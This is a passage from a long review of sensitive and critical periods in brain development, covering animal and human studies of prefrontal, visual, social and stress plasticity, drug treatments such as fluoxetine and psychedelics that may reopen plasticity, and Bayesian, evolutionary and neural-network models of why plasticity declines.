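Isolation deprives a mouse of many things at once. A laboratory at Columbia University has instead switched off particular neurons for a few weeks, using an engineered receptor that quietens them when the mouse is given a certain drug. *Mature parvalbumin interneuron function in prefrontal cortex requires activity* (Canetta, Holt and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this to PV cells in the prefrontal cortex. In another experiment, the laboratory silenced the part of the thalamus that sends signals to this region.

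About 40 days after the last dose, the mice had to dig for food in one of two bowls. At first the smell of the bowl showed which one held the food. Then the rule changed, and the texture of the filling showed it instead. The table gives the average number of trials the mice needed to learn the new rule.

| Cells silenced | Days of age | Silenced mice | Control mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV cells | 14 to 50 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
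| PV cells | 94 to 130 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Thalamus | 20 to 50 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| Thalamus | 90 to 120 | 10.8 | 12.4 |

Only silencing in the young mice had a lasting effect. These mice had learned the original rule as fast as the controls, so their problem was in switching rules. The groups in the PV cell experiment had only five to eight mice each, but the thalamus groups were larger and showed the same pattern.

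In *Adolescent Thalamoprefrontal Inhibition Leads to Changes in Intrinsic Prefrontal Network Connectivity*, Petersen, Raudales and colleagues (2024) narrowed the period to between day 20 and day 35. Silencing the connections from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex during those days was enough to impair mice on the same task when they were adults. One day after the silencing ended, neurons in the upper layers of the prefrontal cortex were already receiving fewer excitatory signals.

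Again, the comparison with younger animals is missing, and the limited evidence suggests that the frontal cortex needs input from the thalamus well before adolescence. *Developmental disruption of the mediodorsal thalamus alters prefrontal dopamine D2 receptor expression* reports that rats whose thalamus was damaged on day 4 were worse, as adults, at ignoring a stimulus that experience had shown to be unimportant. *Early-life medial pulvinar disruption drives schizophrenia-relevant prefrontal inhibitory and cognitive deficits* reports that early damage to another part of the thalamus in primates impaired working memory and inhibition in the prefrontal cortex, while adult damage had weaker effects or none. Such damage is permanent, so the input was also missing throughout adolescence. Silencing the thalamus for two weeks at several ages, starting soon after birth, would show whether the frontal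 cortex needs this input before adolescence, during it, or both.

### Does plasticity move across the cortex?

Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that the whole cortex starts learning as soon as signals reach it from the thalamus, and that only certain synapses in sensory areas later stop changing. They reject the assumption, made in many accounts of adolescence, that plasticity passes from area to area, peaking in sensory cortex in infancy and in the frontal cortex in the teens. If they are right, the frontal cortex has no second sensitive period in adolescence, because it has been plastic all along.

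None of the experiments on mice shows that the frontal cortex is more plastic in adolescence than in childhood, so they do not show that a sensitive period opens in adolescence. They do suggest that one ends by adulthood. A few weeks without the usual activity cause lasting harm in young mice but not in adults, and part of the lasting change is a loss of connections from the thalamus, much as in the visual cortex. The evidence best supports a long sensitive period that begins in childhood or earlier and ends in or after adolescence.

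### Social learning in people

Teenagers do respond to other people differently. In one experiment, 563 people rated how risky everyday situations were, then saw ratings supposedly from teenagers or adults and rated the situations again. Children and adults moved more towards the adults' ratings, while 12- to 14-year-olds moved more towards the teenagers'. The study included the children, adolescents and adults needed to test for a sensitive period, but it only measured whose opinion people followed within a single session, so it did not show that the opinions had a more lasting effect on adolescents. Other studies have found that adolescents become more anxious than adults when others exclude them, but those studies did not include children.

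In 2022, Amy Orben and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in British surveys that followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. People who used social media more than usual for them tended to be less satisfied with their lives a year later, but only at ages 11 to 13 in girls, 14 to 15 in boys, and 19 in both. The gap between the girls' and boys' earlier ages roughly matches the gap in when they go through puberty, and 19 is when many young people leave home.

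A sensitive period might produce this pattern, but the surveys cannot show that social media caused the change. Lower satisfaction also predicted more use a year later. What people do online and whom they meet there also change with age, so an hour of use at 12 differs from an hour at 17. The evidence for a sensitive period in social development is therefore good for young male rodents but only suggestive for human adolescents. In mice, some drugs can reopen an early period for learning from social rewards.

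### Learning from reward

Psychologists often study reward learning by asking people to choose repeatedly between options that pay out with different probabilities. They then fit a model in which each outcome changes what the person expects:

V_new = V_old + α(r − V_old)

Here V is the reward a person expects from an option, r is the reward they receive, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects 0.5 points from an option and gets 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, they will expect 0.55 next time, and with a rate of 0.6 they will expect 0.8.

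Greater plasticity in adolescence would not necessarily produce the highest learning rates, because the best rate depends on the task. A high rate helps a person keep up when payouts change often, but it makes them overreact to luck when payouts are stable overall and vary unpredictably from one trial to the next. A 15-year-old with a higher rate than an adult might be learning more from reward, or might be worse at judging how much a single outcome matters.

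In 2022, Maria Eckstein and colleagues had 291 people aged 8 to 30 each complete three learning tasks in one session. A person's learning rate in one task did not predict their rate in another, and rates sometimes rose with age in one task and fell in another. A measure of how randomly people chose was more consistent across tasks. Fitted learning rates therefore do not seem to measure a single capacity that could peak in adolescence.

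Dividing reward learning into parts may work better. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* (Wittmann, Scheuplein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes crediting a reward to the choice that produced it from tracking how rewarding the surroundings are overall, and reports that the two develop differently during adolescence. But these tasks measure how well people of each age learn when tested, not whether a reward received at 15 shapes later behaviour more than one received at 8 or 30. The case for a sensitive period is therefore weakest for reward learning.

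### Puberty and the stress response

The strongest human evidence comes from children adopted from institutions. Their cortisol response to stress often remains weak for years after they join a family, as it did for children assigned to usual care in the Bucharest trial. *Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development* describes the hypothesis that puberty lets the body reset this response to suit its current surroundings. Megan Gunnar's group tested this hypothesis and found that adopted children's cortisol responses grew stronger during puberty, until they resembled those of children raised by their birth parents.

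The adopted children had already lived in supportive homes for years, so those homes seem to have had an effect at puberty that they did not have in middle childhood. Researchers can also separate the effects of puberty from those of age, because puberty begins anywhere between about 8 and 15, according to *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity*. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* reports that in animals, puberty rather than age increases plasticity.

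Whether the supportive home causes the change is less clear. Cortisol levels and responses normally rise at puberty, and the hormones behind that rise might strengthen a weak response wherever the child lives. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow deprived children whose surroundings stayed harsh, and others who reached a supportive home only after puberty. *Assessing the stability of psychobiological stress reactivity during adolescence* notes that the evidence so far comes from children who had lived in institutions, so it may not apply to milder adversity.

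Adolescents may also find it harder to unlearn fear. In experiments with people and mice, a signal first predicted something unpleasant and then stopped predicting it. Adolescents lost their fear of the signal more slowly than children or adults. In adolescent mice, synapses in part of the prefrontal cortex also changed less. This is one of the few findings that covers all three ages, and it points to lower plasticity in adolescence. Fuhrmann and colleagues suggest that treatments which gradually expose patients to what they fear may therefore work less well in teenagers.

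## Can juvenile plasticity be restored in adults?

Dissolving perineuronal nets or deleting a hormone receptor from astrocytes can restore plasticity in the visual cortex of adult rodents, and a thyroid hormone can briefly reopen imprinting in chicks. The first two treatments need injections into the brain, so doctors could not easily use them to treat adults with amblyopia. Other researchers have tried to restore plasticity by changing the signals the eyes send to the brain, or with drugs that people already take.

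### Darkness followed by light

Kittens that had one eye closed early in life quickly regain acuity in that eye if they then spend ten days in complete darkness. The treatment works as late as 14 weeks of age, when closing the good eye no longer shifts the responses of cortical neurons. However, *Short periods of darkness fail to restore visual or neural plasticity* (2018) reports that ten days of darkness did not help adult cats with the same early history.

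Adult mice regain plasticity after darkness, and *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* (Murase, Lantz and Quinlan, 2017) showed that the return of light is the decisive step. Light activates an enzyme called MMP-9, which breaks down the material around synapses, especially where axons from the thalamus reach the cortex. Mice without MMP-9 did not regain plasticity unless the researchers gave them a different enzyme that digests the same material. *Homeostatic regulation of perisynaptic matrix metalloproteinase 9 (MMP9) activity* (Murase, Winkowski and colleagues, 2019) showed that in adult mice with amblyopia, light reaching only the weak eye was enough to start this breakdown.

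Even a successful treatment may leave some damage. *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses* reports that in cats with amblyopia, the cortex regained its responses to the deprived eye, but the axons carrying that eye's signals did not regain their normal shape.

Ten days of darkness would also be hard on a patient, because it disrupts the body's daily rhythms and can cause hallucinations. In animals, even a brief exposure to light can spoil the effect. Researchers at the State University of New York nevertheless planned to keep adults with amblyopia in the dark for ten days and then train their two eyes together. One of the researchers, Backus, had already spent five days in darkness in 2012, according to SUNY College of Optometry's *Study to Test Light Deprivation as Treatment for Amblyopia in Adults*. trials.co's *Light-deprivation Utilized to Mitigate Amblyopia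 (LUMA)* lists the trial's status as unknown. A second planned trial, listed in Veeva's *The effect of light deprivation on visual functions in adult amblyopes*, has no participants. As far as these entries show, the treatment is still untested in people.

### Silencing a retina

Mark Bear's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses tetrodotoxin, a poison that prevents neurons from firing, to stop the eye from sending any signals. According to *Human deprivation amblyopia*, one injection into the eyeball silences the retina for about 48 hours. *Rapid recovery from the effects of early monocular deprivation* (Fong and colleagues, 2016) reports silencing both retinas of three-month-old kittens that had lost much of their acuity in one eye. The kittens recovered fully once they could use both eyes again.

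The idea of silencing only the good eye came from the adults with amblyopia whose weak eye improved after they lost the good one. If the weak eye improves only because the good eye no longer suppresses it, the improvement should vanish as soon as the good eye works again. If the weak eye's synapses grow stronger while the good eye is silenced, the improvement should last.

Fong, Duffy and colleagues tested these predictions in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (2021). They closed one eye of each mouse from day 26 to day 47. When they opened it, the cortex responded to it about half as strongly as in control mice. They then injected the good eye once. A week later, responses to the weak eye had reached control levels, and they stayed there for the remaining three weeks of recording, even though the good eye was working again. Closing the good eye for a week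 instead produced the same early gain, but the gain faded over the following weeks.

Researchers closed one eye in each of four kittens for three weeks, until day 51, and later silenced the other eye for eight to ten days. The cortex came to respond equally to both eyes and continued to do so for many weeks. In the three kittens whose brains they examined, neurons in the relay nucleus had also regained their normal size.

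A silenced retina, unlike an eye behind a closed lid, sends none of the random activity that can weaken synapses. Fong and colleagues suggest that when the cortex loses its main input, it also adjusts so that weaker signals can strengthen synapses. Once the good eye recovers, it may also help by firing together with the weak one. Permanent loss of the good eye rules out that help, which could explain why such a loss after age 11 improves the weak eye in only about 10 per cent of patients.

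A later study from the same laboratory, published in November 2025, identified short bursts of firing in relay neurons as a necessary step. The neurons begin bursting when they lose their input from the retina, and the bursts resemble activity in the visual system before birth. MIT News' *MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia* reports that silencing one eye causes bursts in the relay neurons of both eyes. When the researchers deleted a calcium channel that the neurons need for bursting, silencing the good eye no longer helped.

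If recovery depends on bursts in both pathways, silencing the weak eye should work too. The researchers silenced it for two days in mice and measured the cortex's responses a week later. According to The Ophthalmologist's *Reversing Amblyopia* (2025), the balance between the eyes was then indistinguishable from that of normally reared mice. Patients would probably prefer this treatment because it leaves the good eye alone.

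These are among the strongest results in animals, but the animals in the 2021 experiments were not fully adult. The mice were late adolescents, and the kittens were about two months old, an age at which closing an eye still shifts ocular dominance in cats. In the title, "after the critical period" means after the age at which covering the good eye brings lasting recovery. MIT News reports that researchers have since repeated the 2021 findings in adults of several species, and in Live Science's *Injecting anesthetic into a 'lazy eye' may correct it, early study suggests*, the vision researcher Dennis Levi says that monkeys show similar results. The 2021 study is also limited because it measured electrical responses and did not formally test how well the animals saw.

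Any injection into the eye carries risks. In cats, ten days of tetrodotoxin caused no damage to the retina or optic nerve visible under a microscope, and monkeys regained full acuity after treatment. *Loss and recovery of neurofilament in the cat lateral geniculate nucleus* (De Paola, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that silencing one retina temporarily reduces a protein that stabilises the internal skeleton of relay neurons. Bear wants to see the weak-eye treatment work in species with visual systems closer to ours before anyone tries it in people.

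### Patching an adult's eye for a few hours

In 2011 Claudia Lunghi, David Burr and Maria Concetta Morrone covered one eye of each of a group of adults with normal sight, leaving the patch on for 150 minutes. They then showed a different pattern to each eye, which makes a viewer see the two patterns alternately. The adults saw the pattern shown to the eye that had been covered for about twice as long as the other, and some effect lasted for up to 90 minutes.

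Patching an eye in these adults strengthened that eye's influence temporarily, whereas closing a kitten's eye weakens it. This suggests that the adults' cortex had turned up its response to a signal that had become faint. The adult visual cortex can therefore adjust quickly, but this is a different kind of plasticity from that of the critical period.

Some researchers have since tried patching the weak eye of people with amblyopia, a treatment called "inverse occlusion". The Ophthalmologist compares this to silencing the weak eye in mice. The comparison may be misleading, because a patched retina keeps firing and so may not cause the bursts that recovery in mice depends on.

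### Fluoxetine and valproate

In 2008 José Fernando Maya Vetencourt and colleagues reported that several weeks of the common antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) made ocular dominance plastic again in adult rats, and that rats with amblyopia recovered their sight when the researchers also closed the good eye. *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* (Caulfield, Young and Mehta, 2025) attributes the effect to weaker inhibition in the visual cortex and higher levels of the growth protein BDNF.

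People with amblyopia have not benefited in the same way. In a trial led by Henri Huttunen and published in 2018, 42 adults took fluoxetine or a placebo for ten weeks. All wore a patch and did daily visual training on a computer. Both groups gained nearly two lines on an eye chart, and the fluoxetine group gained no more than the placebo group. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction* suggests combining fluoxetine with perceptual training, but this trial had already tested that combination. Fong and colleagues add that citalopram, levodopa and donepezil have not shown meaningful clinical benefits for amblyopia either. Donepezil works like the acetylcholine drug that helped adult mice.

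Valproate, a drug for epilepsy, blocks enzymes that make certain genes less active, including the gene for BDNF. In 2013 Judit Gervain, Takao Hensch and colleagues tested whether it helps adults learn absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Few people acquire it without early musical training. Twenty-four men took valproate or a placebo while they practised matching six notes to names, then repeated the training with the other treatment.

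In the first round, men on valproate named about 5 notes out of 18 correctly, compared with 3.5 for men on the placebo and the 3 expected from guessing. The second round did not show the same advantage, perhaps because the men confused the new names with the old ones. The result is interesting because it concerns people, but naming 5 notes out of 18 is far from absolute pitch. The difference was small and the study included few men, so it needs independent replication before it counts as evidence of a reopened critical period.

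### Learning from company in mice

Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University studies how mice learn to associate a place with company. A mouse first spends 30 minutes exploring a box with a different type of bedding in each half. It then spends 24 hours with its cage mates on one bedding and 24 hours alone on the other. Afterwards it explores the box again. If it spent 900 seconds on the social bedding before this training and 1,080 seconds after, its score is 1,080 / 900 = 1.2. A score above 1 means the mouse has come to prefer the bedding it associates with company.

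In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) tested whether male mice at 14 ages between day 21 and day 112 learned to prefer a place associated with social contact. The preference was strongest at day 42, around sexual maturity, and then declined until day 98, when the researchers consider the critical period closed. Females followed a similar course. At days 42 and 98, mice learned equally well to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so the older mice had not lost the ability to learn from rewards in general.

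The age curve is less sharp than these dates suggest. When the researchers analysed each age separately, the preference was significant up to day 56 but not from day 63 onwards. A curve the laboratory later fitted to the same scores explained only 11 per cent of the variation between mice.

The decline matches a change in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. In young mice, the hormone oxytocin causes a lasting weakening of excitatory synapses there, and this effect is much smaller at day 90 than at day 40. MDMA (ecstasy) triggers the release of oxytocin. The researchers gave adult mice a single dose and tested them two days later, when the drug had left the body. The 11 mice given MDMA learned the social preference, while 13 given salt water did not. The effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. Cocaine did not produce it. Blocking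 oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens prevented the effect, and stimulating the oxytocin fibres there with light reproduced it without any drug.

*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) found that four other drugs had the same effect in adult male mice. The table shows how long each drug's immediate effects last in people and how long the mice's restored ability to learn the preference lasted.

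| Drug | Immediate effects in people | Last test at which mice learned | First test at which they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 to 120 minutes | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | 4 weeks | Not reached |

Nardou and colleagues call the two durations proportional. The table covers only five drugs, with tests a week or more apart, so it is better evidence that the drugs rank in a similar order on both durations than that the durations are exactly proportional. Giving 50 times as much LSD did not make the effect last longer.

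The drugs act on different receptors. Blocking one serotonin receptor stopped LSD and psilocybin from working, but not MDMA or ketamine. The researchers therefore looked for a shared later step by comparing gene activity in the nucleus accumbens of mice that could learn the preference and mice that could not, with only three mice per condition. They found 65 genes whose activity differed, many of them involved in building or breaking down the material between cells, which includes perineuronal nets.

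On this basis, Nardou and colleagues speculate that psychedelics could be a "master key" to many critical periods. Repeated doses of ketamine restore ocular dominance plasticity in adult mice, partly by breaking down perineuronal nets. The idea remains a guess at least until the other four drugs undergo similar tests in vision, hearing or movement.

### A reopened period, or better learning in general?

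Caulfield and colleagues review evidence that psychedelics may help adults learn many things, including things that have no critical period. In the 1970s, researchers found that LSD helped rabbits learn that a signal predicted a puff of air or a shock near the eye. In later experiments, psychedelics helped animals avoid danger, lose a fear that was no longer justified and adapt when a rule was reversed. Caulfield and colleagues regard the social learning result as part of this broader pattern, in which the brain gives more weight to new information and less to what it already expects.

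Some of Dölen's results count against a general improvement in learning. Psychedelics did not make adult mice any better at learning to prefer a place paired with cocaine, and MDMA did not increase social learning in juveniles, which were already good at it. But these mice may have had little room to improve. The studies of fear are hard to explain as a return to youth. Adolescents normally lose a fear more slowly than adults do, so a drug that speeds up this learning in adults is not restoring an adolescent's way of learning about danger. A better test would give adults one drug and compare its effects on several equally difficult tasks, only some of which young animals learn better than adults do.

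Human studies cannot yet settle the question. Caulfield and colleagues wrote at the end of 2025 that researchers had still not connected lasting changes in people's behaviour to measured changes in plasticity. Most brain recordings cover the hours when the drug is acting. In one study of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink, more information flowed from the back of the brain to the front and less in the other direction, but the difference was no longer significant by four hours. A test of the critical period account would have to compare learning in the weeks after taking the drug with learning in the weeks after a placebo.

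### The costs of restoring plasticity

A brain that changes more easily may also lose what it has learned more easily. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the perineuronal nets in the amygdala of adult rodents, then taught the animals to fear a sound. When they later played the sound repeatedly without a shock, the fear disappeared for good, as it does in very young animals. In untreated adults, a fear that fades this way often returns. The treatment affected memories formed after the nets were gone. It might help someone avoid a lasting fear, but it could be harmful if it also made memories worth keeping easier to erase.

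Restored plasticity also helps only with the right experience. MDMA did not bring back social learning in mice that were alone when they received it. BrainFacts' *Psychedelics Can Reopen Periods of Heightened Brain Plasticity* suggests that the setting may determine which critical period a drug reopens, and that a person recovering from a stroke might therefore take MDMA alongside intensive physical therapy. If so, a bad setting could do lasting harm.

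Mitchell, Aronitz and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens*, found that covering the good eye for even one day after kittens left a period of darkness blocked any recovery in the weak eye. Without the period of darkness, covering the good eye helps a young kitten's weak eye. They conclude that the good eye's established connections guide the repair of the weak eye's connections.

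### Juvenile plasticity or another kind?

Treatments can restore some features of a young brain, but no experiment has shown that any treatment restores the whole juvenile state. For example, after a kitten was kept in darkness, its weak eye could recover only with the good eye's help, whereas during the critical period the good eye would have competed with the weak one and hindered its recovery.

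Ocular dominance can also shift in ordinary adult mice, so a shift alone does not show that juvenile plasticity has returned. *Optimal level activity of matrix metalloproteinases is critical for adult visual plasticity* reports that the adult shift comes largely from stronger responses to the open eye. The rapid loss of responses to the closed eye seen in young animals is therefore better evidence. Deleting the hormone receptor from astrocytes restored this loss. The retinal experiments show that a damaged pathway can recover, but they did not test whether a few days of eye closure would again weaken the treated cortex's responses to the closed eye.

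The social learning experiments restored both the behaviour and the response to oxytocin, which is good evidence that one juvenile ability returned. However, the search for shared genes compared adult mice only with other adults, so it cannot show whether the changes the drugs caused in the material between cells resemble the state of a six-week-old mouse or produce the same behaviour in a different way.

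## Why would a brain give up plasticity?

A brain that changes easily can learn quickly, but new experience can also overwrite what it already knows. Researchers call this the trade-off between *stability* and *plasticity*. For example, rodents without perineuronal nets permanently lost a learned fear.

Staying plastic has other disadvantages. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, distinguish the disadvantages of building the machinery for learning, of running it and of learning the wrong thing. Fruit fly larvae from lines bred for better learning survive less well when they have to compete, and adult flies that form long-term memories are less resistant to starvation. A cuckoo grows up in the nest of another species, so if it imprinted sexually on its nest-mates, it would learn to court the wrong birds.

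Perineuronal nets also use energy. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, count this as a further disadvantage of plasticity, because an animal that had never been plastic would not need the nets. But if an adult brain uses energy to suppress plasticity, saving energy is unlikely to be the only reason critical periods close.

Plasticity is useful only when there is something uncertain to learn. Male soapberry bugs guard their mates from rivals. In Oklahoma, where storms kill bugs at random and the ratio of males to females varies, males guard more when rivals are common. In Florida the ratio is stable, and males guard the same amount even when experimenters change the ratio in the laboratory. An individual's uncertainty can also shrink as it gathers evidence, so natural selection could favor plasticity that declines with age.

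### How much should the next observation count?

The Bayesian account makes this idea exact. It treats development as estimation, in which a learner starts with an expectation inherited from its ancestors and combines it with evidence according to Bayes' rule. Suppose that a young animal is estimating a fixed quantity, such as how much food its surroundings provide. After each observation, it updates its estimate:

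new estimate = old estimate + w × (observation − old estimate)

This is the same form as the rule for reward learning given earlier, but here the weight w depends on what the learner already knows:

w = v / (v + s)

Here v is the learner's current uncertainty, measured as a variance, and s is the variance of the noise in each observation. If both start at 1, the first observation gets a weight of 1/2 and halves v. The second gets a weight of 1/3, the tenth 1/11 and the hundredth 1/101. The weight tends to zero even though the learning rule stays the same and nothing in the learner ages.

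Suppose instead that the quantity drifts at random between observations, with a variance of 0.01 per step. Each step then adds 0.01 to the learner's uncertainty, and each observation removes some. The two balance when v is about 0.105, so the weight settles near 0.095. This is roughly the weight of the tenth observation in the fixed world, but here it never falls further. A learner in a changing world should therefore keep some plasticity for life.

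This account explains why plasticity often declines gradually, and why the decline depends on experience as well as age. It also explains why noise can slow the decline. With a noise variance of 4, the weight falls from 1/5 to 1/14 by the tenth observation, a smaller proportional drop than from 1/2 to 1/11 with a variance of 1. Rats reared in continuous white noise do keep their auditory plasticity well beyond the usual age. Some animals also seem to learn how changeable their world is. In one species of cichlid fish, adults did better on a learning task if their food supply had changed when they were young, whether it had risen or fallen.

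The account does not explain why some periods end sharply or leave permanent effects. In the example, the weight falls fastest at the start and never reaches zero, whereas a mouse's sensitivity to eye closure rises to a peak and disappears about two weeks later. One of Wiesel and Hubel's kittens had an eye closed for three months and then relied on that eye for 14 months, but most of its cortical neurons still responded only to the other eye. A learner that weighted every day's evidence equally would have based more than four-fifths of its estimate on those 14 months.

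The Bayesian account also doesn't explain the molecular brakes. A learner that is already certain gives new evidence little weight, so it doesn't need perineuronal nets around its neurons to prevent change. Dissolving the nets restores plasticity without giving the animal any reason to doubt what it has learned. The brakes may be how the brain sets a low weight, but then the Bayesian account explains only why a low weight could be useful.

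### Expectations that turn out wrong

Plasticity can briefly rise if early evidence contradicts an inherited expectation. Fawcett and Frankenhuis illustrate this with a male soapberry bug that does not know whether competition for mates is high or low. Suppose each cue is right 75 per cent of the time and every cue he receives indicates high competition. If his initial estimate of the probability of high competition is 50 per cent, it rises to 75, 90 and then 96 per cent, so the first cue changes it most. If his initial estimate is 10 per cent, it rises to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 per cent, so the second and third cues change it most.

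Fawcett and Frankenhuis expect such delayed peaks to be rare, because natural selection should usually have made the inherited expectation accurate. The peaks may also result from allowing only two states of the world. Stamps and Krishnan (2014), in *Individual differences in the potential and realized developmental plasticity of personality traits*, divided danger into 100 levels and gave individuals different inherited expectations but the same experiences. In that model, uncertainty always fell fastest at the start. The same researchers tried a wide range of expectations and cues in *Age-dependent changes in behavioural plasticity* (2017). The effect of a new cue nearly always declined eventually, though in a few cases it rose briefly first.

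One experiment on fruit flies supports the idea that animals change more when experience contradicts their expectations. Larvae differ in how strongly the fruity smell of ethyl acetate attracts them. After training that paired the smell with something unpleasant, flies with an inborn attraction to it changed their behaviour more than flies that already disliked it. But according to *Leveraging big data to uncover the eco-evolutionary factors shaping behavioural development*, such tests of Bayesian models are still relatively rare.

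### Computing the best way to develop

An organism's body and brain take time to build, so they may not change as soon as its estimate does. Karthik Panchanathan, Willem Frankenhuis and Nicole Walasek have therefore modelled organisms that develop step by step. In these models, the world is in one of two states, such as safe or dangerous, and each state favours a different trait. The organism receives imperfect cues about the state. In each period it can add to either trait or wait, but it cannot undo what it has built. Its success as an adult depends on how well its traits match its surroundings.

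A computer finds the best policy by working backwards. It starts with the last period before adulthood and calculates, for every possible history of cues and every set of traits, which choice would leave the most offspring on average. It then moves back one period and finds the best choice there, assuming the organism makes the best choices afterwards, and continues until it reaches birth. A sensitive period appears only if the best policy gives some cues more influence than others. The modellers do not assume one, as *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* points out.

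To measure plasticity, the researchers simulate identical twins that share every experience until a certain age and then receive opposite cues. If the twins differ greatly as adults, the organism was still highly plastic when they separated. The table combines results from several models.

| Surroundings during development | Cues | When plasticity is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Equally reliable throughout, or less reliable with age | Early |
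| Stable | More reliable with age, or most reliable in the middle | Midway, by one of two measures |
| Rarely changing | Moderately or highly reliable | Early, midway or late, depending on the other conditions |
| Often changing | Moderately or highly reliable | Usually late |
| Changing, with one state more common | Unreliable, or adulthood is long | Little or no plasticity at any age |

The midway peak comes from *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021). It might help to explain a sensitive period in adolescence, since attention from peers at 14 predicts a person's adult social standing better than it does at 4. But the peak appears only when the researchers divide the difference between the twins by the largest difference that could still have developed after they separated. Without this correction, early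 separation always has the largest effect, because the twins have longer to diverge. Only the corrected measure suggests that the organism becomes more responsive as it grows.

The main results on environments that change during development come from Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*. In their model, development lasted ten periods, adulthood lasted 1, 5 or 20, and the environment had a 10 to 45 per cent chance of switching states each period. When switches were common, the best policy relied most on the latest cues, because these best predicted adult conditions. Similarly, in bulb mites, food during the last juvenile stages determines whether a male becomes a "fighter" or a "scrambler".

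Where plasticity evolved in this model, it never fell to zero before adulthood, but in models of stable surroundings, organisms sometimes come to ignore cues altogether. Walasek and colleagues therefore suggest that critical periods should be found in traits that evolved in stable conditions and sensitive periods in traits that evolved in changing ones. However, they assumed that plasticity itself does not reduce fitness and that development stops at maturity, so their result describes how plasticity changes before adulthood and cannot explain why adults lose it.

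The ability to undo earlier development could follow a different timetable from the ability to build traits. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* reports that when organisms can dismantle traits they have built, experience typically affects this dismantling most in the middle of development.

These models leave out the best-understood critical periods. Frankenhuis and Walasek note that all the evolutionary models they know of concern information that differs between individuals or generations, such as the number of predators. Every kitten's world contains edges, so a kitten does not need to discover whether its own does, although it may need to learn how its two eyes line up. Nobody had modelled how sensitive periods evolve for such dependable input, so the link between stable surroundings and critical periods in vision is plausible but untested. Walasek, Panchanathan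 and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny*, write that it is still largely unknown why some traits have early sensitive periods and others late ones.

### Forecasting the body instead of the world

In long-lived animals, conditions in infancy often predict adult conditions poorly. This is a problem for the view, described earlier, that children adjust their development to prepare for a dangerous future. Frankenhuis and Walasek report that in models of long-lived species, such preparation helps only if cues are very accurate and conditions change very little over a lifetime.

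Early hardship may instead predict the state of the animal's own body. If a poor start causes damage that shortens life, breeding early could be worthwhile whatever the later surroundings. For macaques in Southeast Asian forests, the food supply in infancy does not predict the supply in adulthood. Yet infants that received less energy because their mothers were under stress grew faster, as if preparing to breed sooner. British women who had a life-shortening disease in childhood were also more likely to have their first child young, even when the disease was unrelated to poverty or an absent father. These findings are correlations, but they show that an early effect can be adaptive without predicting the outside world.

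### Entrenchment as a by-product

Many psychologists and biologists regard sensitive periods as by-products of development rather than adaptations, according to *What do evolutionary models teach us about sensitive periods in psychological development?*. The main theory of this kind is entrenchment, which could arise even if losing plasticity brings no benefit.

Early connectionist models, which were small networks of simple units, suggested how. Each unit's output, a, lies between 0 and 1. In a common version, the size of the change to a unit's weights is proportional to:

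error × a × (1 − a)

Suppose that the correct output is 0. A unit with an output of 0.5 has an error of 0.5, and the product of its error, its output and one minus its output is 0.125. A unit with an output of 0.99 has nearly twice the error, but the product is only about 0.01, so its weights hardly change. Engineers call such a unit *saturated*. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* describes how Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph used saturation in 2000 to explain effects of age of acquisition. Before training, most units have intermediate outputs and change easily. Training pushes their outputs towards 0 or 1, and then even a large error may not change them much.

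Mark Seidenberg and Jason Zevin described a related "paradox of success" in 2006. The better a network generalises from what it has learned, the more it creates the conditions for losing plasticity. One explanation is that such networks learn from their errors, and a successful network makes few. For example, an English speaker who hears two Hindi consonants as the same may never notice a mistake that could prompt new learning.

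Entrenchment is not inevitable under either argument. Saturation depends on the type of unit and how the network is trained. Language models that learned one language before another showed no critical period unless the experimenters reduced their plasticity.

Early learning can also limit later learning by shaping the parts of a system that the rest depends on. *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) studied this in a network with one layer of units between its input and output. A fixed "teacher" network supplied the correct answers, and a "student" network learned to match them. Some students learned from a slightly altered teacher for a million steps, then from the true one for four million. They levelled off at a higher error than a student that learned only from the true teacher, for four million steps.

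The learning rule was the same throughout. Lee and colleagues suggest that the disrupted students learned the true task more slowly because their units had not fully specialised. In another version, they prevented some middle units from learning at first. If this lasted long enough, those units stayed inactive even after they were free to learn, unless the teacher's answers were noisy. The results are preliminary, but they show that a brief early disturbance can have a lasting effect without any programmed closure.

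In a brain, this dependence may also favour closure. Later visual areas learn to use signals from earlier ones, so a change in the earlier areas could make that learning useless. This would be a reason for basic circuits to settle first, as they generally do. But Frankenhuis and Walasek report that few evolutionary models have examined sequences of sensitive periods, so it is not known when selection would favour this order.

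### Exploration that cools with age

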